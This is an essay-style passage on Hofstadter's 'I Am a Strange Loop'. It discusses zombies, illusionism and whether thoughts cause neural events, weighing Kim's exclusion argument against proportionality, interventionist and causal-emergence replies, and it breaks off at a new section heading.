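In the same dialogue, Hofstadter's spokesman calls the "I" a "hallucination hallucinated by a hallucination". He offers this as a truce between physics, in which particles account for every movement, and the everyday belief that an "I" can drive a car to the grocery store. He compares the "I" to a sunset. People say the sun is setting although they know the earth is turning, and this does them no harm. A "hallucination" in this sense is a description that works well in daily life but is wrong about what is physically happening.

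The "I" is harder to recognize as an illusion than the sunset or the marble. Anyone can take the envelopes out of the box and find no marble, but people cannot inspect their own neurons to find that there is no "I". They can perceive it only as a whole, the way they feel the marble when they squeeze the whole stack of envelopes.

Hofstadter's best-known remark in apparent support of the by-product view comes from a parody, and quoting it as his own verdict on consciousness would be misleading. In chapter 22 he imagines a universe physically identical to this one but without any feelings. It contains a copy of his friend and former doctoral student David Chalmers, which also lectures on consciousness and sincerely believes that it is conscious. Hofstadter says that the copy is deluded, because what it takes for consciousness is only a "trivial by-product" of the strange loop in its brain.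 He is making fun of Chalmers's view by describing the copy as it would be if that view were right.

But he says something close to it in earnest. In chapter 20, his spokesman calls our "I"s illusions that are an "inevitable by-product of strange loops", which are in turn a by-product of brains that have symbols and steer bodies through a dangerous world. The character doesn't call the "I" trivial here, and he adds that believing in it has enormous survival value. A passage quoted in Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind* helps to explain why. In it, Hofstadter suggests that the "I" may be just "a useful shorthand" for countless tiny events in the brain. Without such a shorthand, an animal would have to predict its own behaviour molecule by molecule, and it would not live long.

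If belief in an "I" helps people survive, natural selection could have favoured brains that produce it. That would make it unlike the sound of a heartbeat, a by-product that doesn't help anyone survive. Hofstadter seems to mean mainly that a complex brain needed no extra ingredient to produce a self.

Partway through chapter 22, Hofstadter starts to write "Consciousness" with a capital letter when he means a nonphysical essence added to the brain, which he thinks does not exist. He keeps the small letter for what he has been discussing all along, the activity of symbols that perceive one another, which he thinks does exist and is inevitable in a rich enough mind. This distinction removes much of the apparent conflict between the preface, where he calls consciousness a mirage, and chapter 22, where he calls it an inevitable consequence of rich categories.

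### The zombie argument

Chalmers's copy in the other universe is a zombie, a being that is physically identical to a conscious one but has no experience. Chalmers uses zombies to argue against physicalism, the view that the physical facts determine all other facts, including facts about experience. The argument has three steps.

1. A world physically identical to this one but without experience is conceivable.
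2. If such a world is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.

"Conceivable" means that the description contains no contradiction, even for someone who thinks it through completely. A round square is not conceivable. The last step follows from what physicalism is. If the physical facts fixed the facts about experience, as the arrangement of paint on a canvas fixes the picture, then nothing could match this world physically and lack experience. Chalmers believes that laws of nature link brains to experience in this world, so he does not think a zombie could exist here. He claims only that those laws could have been different while physics stayed the same.

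Many physicalists reject the second step. They say people can apparently conceive of water that isn't H₂O, even though it couldn't exist, because water *is* H₂O. The usual reply, which goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke, is that these people are really imagining some other clear liquid that looks and tastes like water. They can make this mistake because something can seem like water without being water. The same mistake is harder to make about pain, since anything that feels exactly like pain apparently is pain.

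Hofstadter instead rejects the first step. He begins with two identical machines, each proving a theorem about angles in a circle. Machine Q is ecstatic about its proof, while Machine Z praises the proof's beauty in the same words but feels nothing. Hofstadter admits that Chalmers would object, because the laws of nature in one universe would apply equally to identical machines. So he moves Machine Z to a separate universe with the same physics, where zombie audiences watch Marx Brothers films and laugh in all the right places.

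Hofstadter finds this "unacceptably silly". Many readers will agree, but an idea can be silly without being contradictory, and Hofstadter acknowledges that Chalmers is fully aware of how crazy it seems. Hofstadter also attributes to Chalmers the view that feelings have no physical effects, but Chalmers leaves that question open.

Hofstadter's better objection comes from Dennett. People who say they are imagining a zombie often imagine a creature with glazed eyes and a mechanical voice instead. The sceptic in chapter 20 makes this mistake when he supposes that a mere strange loop would "drone" the word "purple" on seeing a flower. A real zombie would sound as delighted as a conscious person. If people have pictured the wrong creature, their confidence that zombies are conceivable is little evidence that they are.

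This objection is relevant to the first step and is a useful warning. But a careful person can imagine the zombie laughing, blushing and writing love poems, and still think it makes sense to ask whether it feels anything. Dennett and Hofstadter believe the question would become pointless if the person also imagined every detail of the brain. They may be right, but nobody can imagine a brain in that much detail, so neither side can use the result as evidence.

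### Racing power and leaf piles

Hofstadter also uses his comparison of consciousness with a racing car's power to answer the zombie argument. Two otherwise identical cars can differ in whether they have a power moonroof, but not in whether they have racing power, and he thinks consciousness is like racing power.

If Hofstadter is right, zombies are as absurd as a perfect copy of a racing engine that delivers no power in a world with the same physics. But nobody can yet derive experience from a brain's workings as an engineer can derive an engine's power from its design, so the comparison explains what physicalists believe without giving Chalmers a reason to agree.

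Hofstadter uses leaf piles to parody belief in a hidden essence. He imagines a school of thinkers called liphosophers, who hold that every pile of leaves contains one dollop of a nonphysical, undetectable quality named Leafpilishness, while haystacks and portions of French fries contain none. He challenges this view by asking how many leaves a pile needs before it gets its dollop, and what happens if an ant is crawling in it or if two piles share some leaves. He also asks whether a pile could accidentally receive two dollops, or receive none and so become a zombie leaf pile.

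He then asks the same sort of questions about Consciousness: which physical things receive it, what glue holds it to a brain, whether the glue can wear out, and whether one person's dollop could end up in someone else. If a believer says the amount varies, Hofstadter asks what happens to the surplus as a person develops dementia.

These questions are a serious problem for anyone who thinks of the soul as a kind of stuff. They are less of a problem for Chalmers, who believes that laws connect experience with physical processes. Anything with mass has gravity, and nothing extra is needed to attach gravity to a planet. Chalmers thinks that certain physical systems have experience in the same way, though under a law that physics leaves out. He still has to explain which systems these are, and whether the law has a sharp boundary when brains differ only by degrees. Hofstadter avoids the boundary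 problem because he thinks consciousness itself comes in degrees.

A more important difference is that nobody has ever had a reason to believe in leafpilishness, since everything people know about leaf piles concerns leaves. People do seem to have a reason to believe in experience, because they feel pains such as toothaches. The parody works only if this apparent evidence is misleading, and the comparison with leaf piles can't establish that it is.

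At the end of the chapter, Hofstadter asks whether a zombie could *believe* that it is conscious. He lists verbs that run from "agonize" and "enjoy" through "notice", "believe" and "know" to "bounce" and "stop", and asks which of them apply to a zombie. If sincere belief involves feeling, a zombie can't have it, yet the story of the deluded lecturer depends on the zombie believing what it says. This is a fair complaint about how people tell the story, but Chalmers can tell it differently. He can say that the zombie's brain is in the state that leads it to say "I am conscious", and leave open whether that state counts as a belief. The list of verbs may include unclear cases, but that doesn't show that there is no difference between feeling and its absence.

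So Hofstadter's replies make the first step of the zombie argument look odd without refuting it. To refute it, a physicalist would have to find a contradiction in the idea of a zombie. Failing that, a physicalist could undermine it by explaining why zombies would seem conceivable to people even if people were entirely physical.

### How much of the zombie description Hofstadter accepts

Hofstadter denies that human beings have an extra ingredient that zombies lack. He considers the charge that, on his theory, "we all are unconscious but we all *believe* we are conscious", and replies that this is a fair description of what he thinks. But he still holds that people have an inner life, because in his view having one never depended on an extra ingredient.

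The philosopher Keith Frankish has developed a similar position, called illusionism, in more detail. *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) introduces it with the example of someone who appears to move objects by thought alone. One scientist might accept the power as real and revise physics, a more cautious one might look for a known force behind it, such as electromagnetism, and a third might look for a trick. Illusionists take the third approach to the felt qualities of experience. They think experiences lack these qualities but seem to have them because introspection, the brain's means of tracking its own states, misrepresents those states.

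Many physicalists hold a weaker view, that felt qualities are real physical properties of the brain and people are mistaken only in thinking them private, simple or impossible to describe. Frankish doubts this view is stable, because he cannot see what is left of a felt quality without these features. Hofstadter's words fit both views. He treats consciousness as real but widely misunderstood when he says it is the dance of symbols, but he sounds like Frankish when he agrees that people are unconscious and merely believe otherwise.

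Frankish accepts that human beings are zombies in the technical sense, but he denies that this makes them "all dark inside", as Chalmers says a zombie would be. He thinks that having an inner life means being aware of one's own states in a way that creates the illusion of felt qualities. Zombies would have this awareness too, since their brains would work just as ours do.

He also uses zombies against Chalmers. A zombie would insist that it was conscious, and physical processes alone would explain why. The same processes make human beings insist that they are conscious. If science can fully explain why people believe in something without supposing that it exists, as it might with UFOs, then their belief is poor evidence for it. Chalmers sets out this reasoning himself and concedes that it has force, but he rejects the conclusion because he thinks people are directly acquainted with their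 experiences. This is a stronger objection to the zombie argument than the leaf piles, because it explains why the apparent evidence for experience might be misleading.

### Who has the illusion?

A common objection is that an illusion needs someone to experience it. The sceptic in chapter 20 asks on whom the brain plays the trick, if the "I" is a trick that the brain plays. Hofstadter's spokesman doesn't answer very directly at first. Later he says that symbols perceive the activity of symbols, round and round, which implies that the illusion has no separate observer.

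Frankish gives a fuller answer, based on Dennett's work. Dennett compares introspection to the icons on a computer screen, which let a person move files without knowing what happens inside the machine. But he warns that nobody inside the brain is watching a screen; if anything is the audience, it is the whole person. Once one part of the brain has represented a state in a certain way, many other parts each contribute to the reaction, though none of them understands anything by itself. One part may affect what the person says, another their mood, and another what they remember.

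This deals well with the question of who is fooled, because a system can misrepresent itself without containing an observer. A phone with a faulty battery gauge, for example, may register a half-full battery as empty and shut down. The phone misrepresents its own state, and the error has effects, but there is no observer inside the phone who is deceived.

The example also shows why many people find illusionism unconvincing. Nothing seems to the phone to be the case, but when a person has an illusion, something does seem to them to be the case, and this seeming itself looks like an experience. The philosopher John Searle argued that for consciousness the appearance *is* the reality, so if it seems to someone exactly as if they are having an experience, they are having one.

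Frankish replies that "seems" has two meanings. If "it seems to me that I am in pain" means that I have an experience that feels like pain, Searle is right, but trivially so. If it means that my brain represents me as having a state with a painful quality, the representation could be false. Frankish illustrates such errors with an example from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. The Penrose triangle is a drawing of a solid triangle that could not exist in three dimensions, but the psychologist Richard Gregory built an ungainly object that looks exactly like it from one angle. Humphrey suggests that a brain state might be equally unremarkable from outside and yet appear to have impossible qualities in introspection.

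The reply shows that illusionism does not contradict itself, but a critic can say that it only moves the problem. According to *Are Feels Real?*, a response to Frankish, the supposed misrepresentation yields the same privacy and felt quality that made consciousness puzzling. In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) replies to critics that this kind of objection begs the question, because the dispute is about whether the felt quality is real or illusory.

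The critics can't assume that introspection is accurate about consciousness, since it is often wrong about other things. But Frankish's account is still a research programme, and he admits that illusionists have yet to explain why the illusion is so vivid. Until someone does, a person with a toothache has little reason to prefer his account to the obvious one, that the pain is just as it feels.

Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, is sceptical of illusionism for a different reason. He points out that philosophers define technical terms such as "qualia" and "phenomenal property" largely by means of one another. If the terms have no clear meaning, it is unclear what the illusion is an illusion *of*. He considers the option of neither asserting nor denying that such properties exist. Hofstadter could take this option and keep his point about the marble, which doesn't depend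 on the technical terms.

Illusionists and Hofstadter agree that an illusion can be powerful and useful. Humphrey thinks natural selection shaped the appearance of magical inner qualities because that appearance makes people value their lives. Hofstadter similarly thinks the "I" helps people survive. Frankish and Sklutova (2022), in *Illusionism and its place in contemporary philosophy of mind*, describe the illusion as arising from the limitations of introspection. Hofstadter likewise traces the "I" to people's inability to perceive their own neurons.

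But Hofstadter and Frankish describe different illusions. Hofstadter uses the envelopes to show how people can mistake many small events for a single solid thing, which convincingly explains how they come to believe in an indivisible self. Frankish asks whether a toothache has the painful quality it seems to have. A person could agree with Hofstadter that nobody has an indivisible self and still think that the toothache hurts exactly as it seems to.

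## Whether thoughts can push neurons around

Even if thoughts are real patterns of brain activity, as Hofstadter holds, neurons alone might cause behaviour, and thoughts might have no effect on it. In a 1965 essay, "Mind, Brain, and Humanist Values", the neuroscientist Roger Sperry asked "who pushes whom around in the population of causal forces" inside the skull. Hofstadter quotes the essay at length in chapter 2 of *I Am a Strange Loop*, and Nenu thinks it shaped Hofstadter's whole approach to the subject.

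Sperry answered that the brain has a chain of command with ideas near the top. He thought that ideas have as much causal power as molecules, cells or nerve impulses, and that they cause other ideas, both in the same brain and, through communication, in distant ones. He also called consciousness an "active, operational force". The word "force" is awkward for Hofstadter, a physicist's son who grew up believing in only four basic forces: gravity, electromagnetism and the two that act inside atomic nuclei. But Hofstadter was also sure that religious dogmas have caused wars and that nostalgia led Chopin to write one of his études, so he needed to explain how ideas could be causes without adding a fifth force.

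### The domino computer

In chapter 3, Hofstadter imagines a computer made of dominoes. Each domino has a spring that stands it up again shortly after it falls, so signals can run along the same chain repeatedly, split, join and go round in loops. With enough chains, a network could test whether a number is prime. To enter 641, the operator lays 641 dominoes end to end in a reserved stretch and tips over the first domino in the network. One loop checks whether 641 is divisible by 2, another checks 3, and so on. If any loop finds a divisor, a signal runs down a chain called the divisor stretch. Since 641 is prime, the divisor stretch never falls.

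An onlooker who doesn't know what the network is for points to a domino in the divisor stretch and asks why it never falls. One answer is that the domino before it never falls, which is true but only raises the same question about that domino. Another is that 641 is prime. Hofstadter considers this second answer far more informative, although it mentions nothing physical.

Hofstadter then imagines monitoring a single neuron in his own brain that stays silent while he listens to Fats Domino. Someone could explain its silence by saying that the neurons feeding into it never fire together, or that he doesn't care for the music. He warns against concluding that this neuron controls his musical taste, since it is only one of many that contribute, like a voter in a national election.

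### The careenium

The domino computer has no symbols, so Hofstadter adds a second model, the careenium. It is a frictionless pool table covered with huge numbers of tiny magnetic marbles, called simms, which race about, hitting each other and the walls. Simms that meet slowly enough stick together, and over time they form large clusters that lose a few simms at the edges and gain others. Hofstadter calls the clusters "simmballs" because they act as symbols. The walls bend slightly when something touches the table or a breeze blows on it. This changes how the simms bounce, which gradually moves the clusters. One cluster might always respond to breezes and another to sharp knocks. Someone who knew how to read the clusters could work out what had been happening outside.

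Seen close up, the careenium consists of simms bouncing off big, nearly motionless clusters, like balls in a pinball machine. In a sped-up film shot from far away, the simms blur into a grey background. The clusters now move about and trigger each other in ways that fit what they stand for, so that one idea seems to lead to another. Hofstadter says that which view is true depends on the level one chooses to look at, and he thinks both are consistent with the laws of physics.

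Hofstadter imagines a physicist who objects that the clusters are "mere epiphenomena", meaning that a complete explanation could leave them out. Hofstadter agrees that such an explanation exists, but says nobody could understand it and it would have no natural place to stop. For example, in November 1993 he read that a comet would hit Jupiter eight months later. The news must have delayed some of its readers by a second or two, and so caused minor car accidents that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Anyone who tried to explain one of those accidents particle by particle would have to include the comet.

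### Causation or good explanation?

Hofstadter stresses that no extra force acts on the dominoes, but he still says that the primality of 641 plays a causal role, because "the most efficient and most insight-affording explanation" depends on it. *Do Neurons Push Thoughts Around?* (Maden, 2025), a popular account of the chapter, describes mental properties as governing the physical, which suggests more than Hofstadter's argument supports. The argument has four steps.

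1. The laws of physics, acting on each domino and its neighbours, account for every fall.
2. The best explanation of why a certain domino stays up is that 641 is prime.
3. If the best explanation of an event depends on some fact, that fact is one of the event's causes.
4. So the fact that 641 is prime is one of the causes of the domino's staying up.

The third step is doubtful. The philosopher Marc Lange gives the example of a mother who fails to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children. The best explanation is that 23 is not divisible by 3, but it seems odd to say that a truth of arithmetic *caused* her to fail.

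Efficiency also depends on who is explaining. Hofstadter says that people think in terms of wars and mosquitoes rather than particles because they are "victims of our macroscopicness". A being with a vast memory and unlimited patience might not need these shortcuts. If human limitations were the only reason for mentioning thoughts, it would be hard to argue that thoughts cause anything in their own right.

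Hofstadter has a better argument, though he doesn't separate it from the one about efficiency. When he was eight, his mother put on a record of a Chopin étude and he instantly fell in love with it. If she had lowered the needle a millisecond later, every molecule of air in the room would have followed a different path, but he would have heard the same music and loved it just as much. If she had put on another record, he might not have. So his reaction depended on which piece was playing, not on the path each molecule took. This would be true even for a being who could follow every molecule, because it concerns what would have happened, not how people find it convenient to talk.

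### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim developed the best-known argument against higher-level causes over several decades, notably in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). Suppose a woman wants a drink and reaches for a glass. Kim's premises, simplified, are these.

1. *Dependence.* Her desire supervenes on activity in her brain, so it could not have been different without some physical difference.
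2. *Distinctness.* The desire is not the same thing as that brain activity.
3. *Closure.* The movement of her arm has a sufficient physical cause, namely the brain activity.
4. *Exclusion.* If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else at that time also causes it, unless the event has two independent causes, as when two bullets strike a man's heart at once.
5. *No double causes.* The desire and the brain activity are not like two bullets.

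It follows that the desire does not cause her arm to move.

Kim argues that limiting the claim to thoughts causing other thoughts does not avoid the problem. Hofstadter says something similar to this limited claim about the careenium, where the clusters push each other about "at their own isolated symbolic level". Kim's reason is that the woman's next thought also depends on activity in her brain, so her desire can cause that thought only by causing the activity, which already has a sufficient physical cause.

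Kim aimed the argument at philosophers who accept dependence and closure but refuse to identify the mental with the physical, and he thought they should give up distinctness. In his view, a desire is whatever state does a certain job, such as making a thirsty person look for water. In human beings a brain state does that job, so a desire for water can move an arm. He did not think the felt qualities of experience, such as the feeling of thirst, could be defined by a job in this way. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), he reluctantly accepted that they have no effects.

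Hofstadter accepts dependence and closure. He can reject distinctness for any particular thought, since he takes a thought to consist of what the neurons are doing, as a traffic jam consists of cars. But he believes the same kind of thought could occur in a careenium or any other medium with the right patterns. Being a desire for water is therefore a different property from being a particular pattern of firing neurons, so Kim's argument applies again, this time to properties. Did the woman's arm move because her brain activity was a desire for water, or because it was that exact pattern of firing?

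Hofstadter would say that both are causes, so he must reject the exclusion premise. He in effect already does so in the domino example, where he counts both answers to the onlooker as correct. His position is reasonable only if he can explain why the two causes do not compete.

Exclusion seems to rule out too much, which is one reason to distrust it. In chapter 2, Hofstadter asks whether cars cause smog and jokes cause laughter, or whether there are only particles pushing one another. If a lower-level cause always excludes a higher-level one, cars do not cause smog. Kim replied that a car is simply its parts in a certain arrangement, and that a whole can have powers that none of its parts has. For example, a ten-kilogram table can break a foot, although none of its molecules can. This is a good reply for a particular car, but it does not settle whether a property that many arrangements could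 share, such as being a desire for water, is ever a cause.

### Proportionality

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo argued that such causes need not compete. In his example, a pigeon named Sophie has been trained to peck at anything red. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's scarlet color is enough to make her peck, but she would also have pecked at a crimson one. Yablo thinks a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means it should include everything the effect requires and nothing more. By this standard, Sophie pecks because the triangle is red.

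Yablo thinks mental states are related to brain states in much the same way as being red is related to being scarlet. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so the two don't compete as causes the way two bullets do. If the woman would have reached for the glass as long as she wanted a drink, whichever exact neurons had fired, then her desire is proportional to the movement, while the exact firing includes detail that the movement didn't depend on. This also expresses well what is right in the Chopin story.

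But proportionality may be a rule about which cause to mention rather than which things are causes. If someone drinks a litre of poison when a spoonful would have killed them, the litre still kills them. Kim could likewise say that this particular scarlet surface sent light into Sophie's eye and that "red" is only the more useful word for it. Yablo's reply to the exclusion argument partly survives this objection, because even if scarlet is a cause, red may be one too.

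### Interventions

According to the philosopher James Woodward, one thing causes another, roughly, if an intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is a change from outside that affects the second thing only through the first. This fits how scientists test causes. To find out whether a fertiliser makes plants grow, a researcher gives it to some plants and not to others.

The domino computer passes such a test. If the operator adds one domino to the input, the number becomes 642, which is even, so the divisor stretch falls. If she adds another, it becomes 643, which is prime, and the divisor stretch stays up. Many dominoes elsewhere in the network behave differently with 643 than with 641, but the one the onlooker asked about stays up both times because both numbers are prime.

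The test also removes the oddity of treating arithmetic as a cause. The cause is that someone put a prime number of dominoes in the input stretch, an ordinary fact that anyone could change by using a different number, even though nobody can stop 641 from being prime. Likewise, Lange's mother could have succeeded with 24 strawberries. Thoughts are even less of a problem, since people change one another's thoughts all the time. If a friend tells a man that the shop has closed, he believes it and walks home instead.

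Woodward takes an example in the brain from experiments in Richard Andersen's laboratory. The researchers recorded from neurons in monkeys' parietal cortex and worked out from the overall activity which target a monkey meant to reach for. Individual neurons fired somewhat differently from one trial to the next even when the target was the same. So the monkey would presumably have made the same reach on a given trial if its neurons had fired slightly differently, but still in a pattern that goes with that target.

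Christian List and Peter Menzies used this idea in 2009 to reverse Kim's conclusion. They count something as a cause if the effect occurs when it is present and would not occur if it were absent, judging by the situations most like the actual one. The monkey's intention meets both conditions, so it is the cause of the arm movement. The exact pattern of firing fails the second, because without it another pattern for the same intention would probably have occurred and the arm would have moved anyway. List and Menzies stress that this depends on the facts. If the slightest change in the firing would have produced a different movement, the exact firing would be the cause instead.

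Michael Baumgartner argued that Woodward's approach has trouble with thoughts that depend on neurons. Nobody can change such a thought without changing the neurons, which also affect the arm. If the neurons count as a separate route to the arm, nobody can intervene on the thought in the sense Woodward requires. Woodward responded by allowing interventions that also change whatever the supposed cause depends on. This seems right for physical patterns. An engineer can't heat the gas in a cylinder without changing how its molecules move, but that is no reason to deny that the heat drives the piston.

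Woodward's amendment does not help someone who thinks that felt pain is nonphysical and accompanies brain activity, since any drug that removed the pain would, like an anaesthetic, change the brain activity too. The replies to Kim therefore support the view that thoughts are causes if thoughts are patterns of brain activity, but they bring the dispute about epiphenomenalism no closer to being settled.

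Kim also objected that making a difference is not enough. If a gardener forgets to water some flowers and they die, his forgetting made a difference, but it did not produce their death in the way that a frost would have. Kim thought that people want their decisions to *produce* their actions. A physicalist can answer that a decision does produce the action, because it consists of neurons that do. In the same way, a crowd can break down a door although each person pushes only on what is in front of them.

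The physicist David Deutsch, who reviewed Hofstadter's book for Physics World, goes further and questions whether pushing belongs in the argument at all. He says that physical laws can't push anything either, because they are only predictions and explanations. He is right about laws, but particles do exert forces on one another, which is probably why Kim's idea of production is appealing. If "push" means exerting a force, Hofstadter has not shown that thoughts push neurons beyond what neurons do to one another, and he says himself that they don't. If it means making a difference to what neurons do, the domino and Chopin examples, together with Woodward's test, make a good case that thoughts push neurons.

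### Effective information

List and Menzies ask only whether something makes a difference. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025) tries to measure how much each level of description contributes. His example is a thermostat that reads 20°C. One could in theory predict the reading from the positions and speeds of all the particles in the room, but countless other arrangements would have given the same reading, so the room's temperature was necessary for it but the exact arrangement of particles was not.

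In 2013, Hoel and colleagues, including Tononi, began using an existing measure called effective information to compare levels. To calculate it, one sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information is the mutual information between the two, or how much one learns about the next state by knowing the chosen one.

Take a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it goes at random to 1, 2 or 3, with equal chances. From state 4, it always stays at 4. If an experimenter sets it to each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time. Someone who doesn't know the starting state is therefore choosing between four equally likely outcomes, which amounts to 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning that the system started at 4 removes all of it. Learning that it started at 1, 2 or 3 leaves three equally likely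 outcomes, or log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Since this happens three quarters of the time, the average uncertainty left is about 1.19 bits, and so

effective information = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits

Now treat states 1, 2 and 3 as a single state A, and call the remaining state B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If the experimenter sets the system to A and B equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the starting state removes all of it. The effective information is 1 bit, higher than before, even though the new description leaves out detail.

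Hoel calls such an increase causal emergence. It suggests that describing the brain in terms of thoughts could capture more about causes than describing it in terms of neurons. The cognitive scientist Simon DeDeo draws this conclusion in Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), saying that desires and beliefs are "not just shorthand for the real causes". On his view, a more detailed description would miss the real causes.

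But the two calculations used different inputs. States 1, 2 and 3 together made up three quarters of the trials in the first calculation, and they make up only half when the system is set to A half the time. Suppose the experimenter sets the four small states with frequencies 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. The next states then have the same frequencies, which gives about 1.79 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the starting state leaves 1.58 bits of uncertainty half the time and none otherwise, for an average of 0.79. The difference is exactly 1 bit, so the small states carry just as much information as the groups. If A occurs three quarters of the time, as in the first calculation, the grouped description carries only 0.81 bits.

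This result is general, since grouping states can never add information if the inputs stay the same. Renzo Comolatti and Hoel acknowledge in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) that the overall measure does not rise when it is calculated from the frequencies a system actually shows, and that Scott Aaronson had raised this as a criticism. After Hoel sent him a five-page reply, Aaronson stood by what he had written in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. Hoel maintains in *A primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson misunderstood the theory.

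Hoel argues that the change of inputs is the point. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), he compares a system to a communication channel, such as a noisy telephone line. The engineer Claude Shannon showed that the amount of information a line carries depends on how often one sends each signal, up to a maximum called the line's capacity. In the four-state example, the capacity is 1 bit. Trying the two groups equally often uses all of it, whereas trying all four states equally often wastes some, because states 1, 2 and 3 have the same effect.

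This makes the grouped description an excellent guide for controlling the system. Someone trying to influence a friend does better by thinking about the friend's beliefs than by picking patterns of neural firing at random. But an experimenter who chose the small states with the right frequencies could control the four-state system just as well, so the example doesn't show that the groups have any power the small states lack.

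### Hoel's revision and its critics

In his 2025 version, Hoel replaces effective information with two simpler quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability that the effect follows from it. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability that the effect follows when the system starts in some other state. In the four-state example, with equal inputs, grouping the states raises average sufficiency from 0.5 to 1 and average necessity from 0.83 to 1. Hoel reports that gains like these can appear even when the inputs at the two levels match, so he no longer depends on the assumption that Aaronson criticised.

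Hoel also uses a version based on information, which divides the information a description carries by the most that a description with that number of states could carry. With matching inputs, both descriptions of the four-state system carry 1 bit. The detailed description has four states and could carry 2 bits, so it scores 0.5, while the grouped description has two states and could carry only 1 bit, so it scores 1. The grouped description scores higher because the detailed one contains distinctions that make no difference to what happens next. Hoel's measure is thus roughly a numerical version of Yablo's proportionality, and someone who thinks that proportionality concerns only good explanation will say the same about the measure.

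The revision also restores a causal role for the lower levels. In the 2013 theory, the level with the most effective information excluded all the others, which reversed Kim's argument and left neurons with no causal role. Hoel came to find this counterintuitive. He now starts with a system's smallest states, combines them into larger and larger groups, and credits each level with whatever it adds. In one system with eight states, the score rises from 0.66 to the maximum of 1 once the four states that behave alike form one group. On this account neurons and thoughts can both contribute, which is close to what Hofstadter's account needs.

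In *Causal Emergence* (2022), Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee criticised the 2017 version of the theory, arguing that interventions on Hoel's groups can be ambiguous. Setting the four-state system to A could mean setting it to 1, 2 or 3. The choice doesn't matter there because all three have the same effect, but if the members of a group behave differently, the result depends on which one the experimenter chooses. They also show that leaving out a variable before grouping states can give a different model from leaving it out afterwards. In his 2025 paper, Hoel discards groupings that don't match the behaviour of the underlying states. This should remove many of the ambiguous cases, though he says the condition might be relaxed for larger systems.

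*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A grouping is usable only if one can predict later groups from earlier ones and infer the small states from a group with reasonable accuracy. The four-state example meets the first condition perfectly but does badly on the second, because someone who knows only that the system is in A has a one-in-three chance of guessing the exact state. Thoughts might do much worse on the second condition, because a great many firing patterns could correspond to the same thought.

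Hoel concedes that causal emergence disappears if every lower-level state leads to exactly one next state and no two lead to the same one. An idealised careenium, sealed off from the outside and obeying Newton's laws exactly, would meet both conditions. He answers that only a model of the whole universe could be so complete, and that nobody could intervene in such a model from outside, so it would contain no causes at any level. That is a fair point about the models scientists use. But his concession means that causal emergence occurs only where the lower-level description leaves something uncertain or lets several causes lead to one effect, and physicists don't agree on whether any uncertainty would remain in a complete description of nature.

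Researchers have applied the earlier version of the theory to brain scans, among other data. To test Hofstadter's claim with it, they would need to know which groups of brain states correspond to which thoughts and then check whether those groups score better than others, which nobody can yet do.

### Did Hofstadter disown the argument?

Deutsch sees "no escape" from the domino argument, and he considers it arbitrary to treat explanations in terms of particles as more fundamental than others. But he complains in Physics World that Hofstadter "eventually disowns" the argument. As evidence, he reports Hofstadter as saying that consciousness, "in its guise as free will", cannot "push material stuff around" because physical law is enough to determine how matter behaves.

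The quoted words come from chapter 22, where Hofstadter lists riddles for people who believe in Consciousness with a capital letter, the nonphysical essence that he rejects. In the last one, he asks how a "dollop" of this essence could push matter around without conflicting with physical law. He doesn't mention free will there, and the passage isn't about the activity of symbols, which is what he means by consciousness. So it isn't evidence that he gave up the domino argument.

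Hofstadter relies on the argument when he discusses free will in chapter 23. He writes that "our wants do indeed cause us to do things", and adds in brackets that they do so at least to the extent that 641's primeness can make a domino fall. But he denies that wants are *free*. He compares a decision to a vote in which stronger desires have more votes. If he wants a second helping of noodles but also wants not to gain weight, the stronger desire wins. He did not choose how strong each desire would be, and the world then limits what he can do about it, like the hedges of a maze. A desire can decide the vote without being free in any further sense, so chapter 23 counts against Deutsch's charge.

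Deutsch could have found better evidence elsewhere. In chapter 4, Hofstadter discusses the float in a toilet tank and a spot of light in a San Francisco museum that darts away from anyone who tries to touch it. People say that the toilet is trying to fill or that the light is teasing them. He calls such language of goals and desires "nothing but a more efficient rewording" of talk about mechanics, which makes desires sound like a convenience. In chapter 12 he says that "the actual motors driving reality" seem to be among the tiny things. Yet he ends the same chapter by saying that, for most purposes, the truest way to think about brains is that ideas and desires push the small parts around. Hofstadter is inconsistent about how much the argument proves, though he does not disown it.

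Nenu resolves the inconsistency by reading Hofstadter as holding that downward causation is "ultimately illusory" and that physical causes come first. His best evidence is a passage on page 691 of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where Hofstadter writes that the tangle of symbols creates the illusion "that there is no inviolate level". The inviolate level is the neurons, which people can't see. The loop among the symbols leaves the neurons untouched, just as the loop in *Drawing Hands* leaves Escher untouched.

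The passage rules out thoughts having their own power over neurons, but it does not imply that thoughts make no difference. Nenu's word "illusory" is therefore too strong if it covers every kind of downward causation. The illusion is that a self stands apart from the neurons and gives them orders. A desire for noodles affects which neurons fire next, just as adding a domino to the 641 affects which dominoes fall. In both cases, each neuron or domino still responds to its neighbours by the same rules.

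## Whether explaining the self explains experience: infants, animals and machines

Thoughts could affect neurons even if having those thoughts felt like nothing. Hofstadter denies that this is a real possibility, because he takes the self and consciousness to be the same phenomenon. If he is right, explaining how a brain comes to have an "I" also explains experience.

This identity has testable consequences. If self and consciousness are the same thing, no creature can have one without the other. Hofstadter adds that both come in degrees, and that any given being has them to the same degree. A creature with only a faint self should therefore have only faint experience.

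### Why Hofstadter treats them as one

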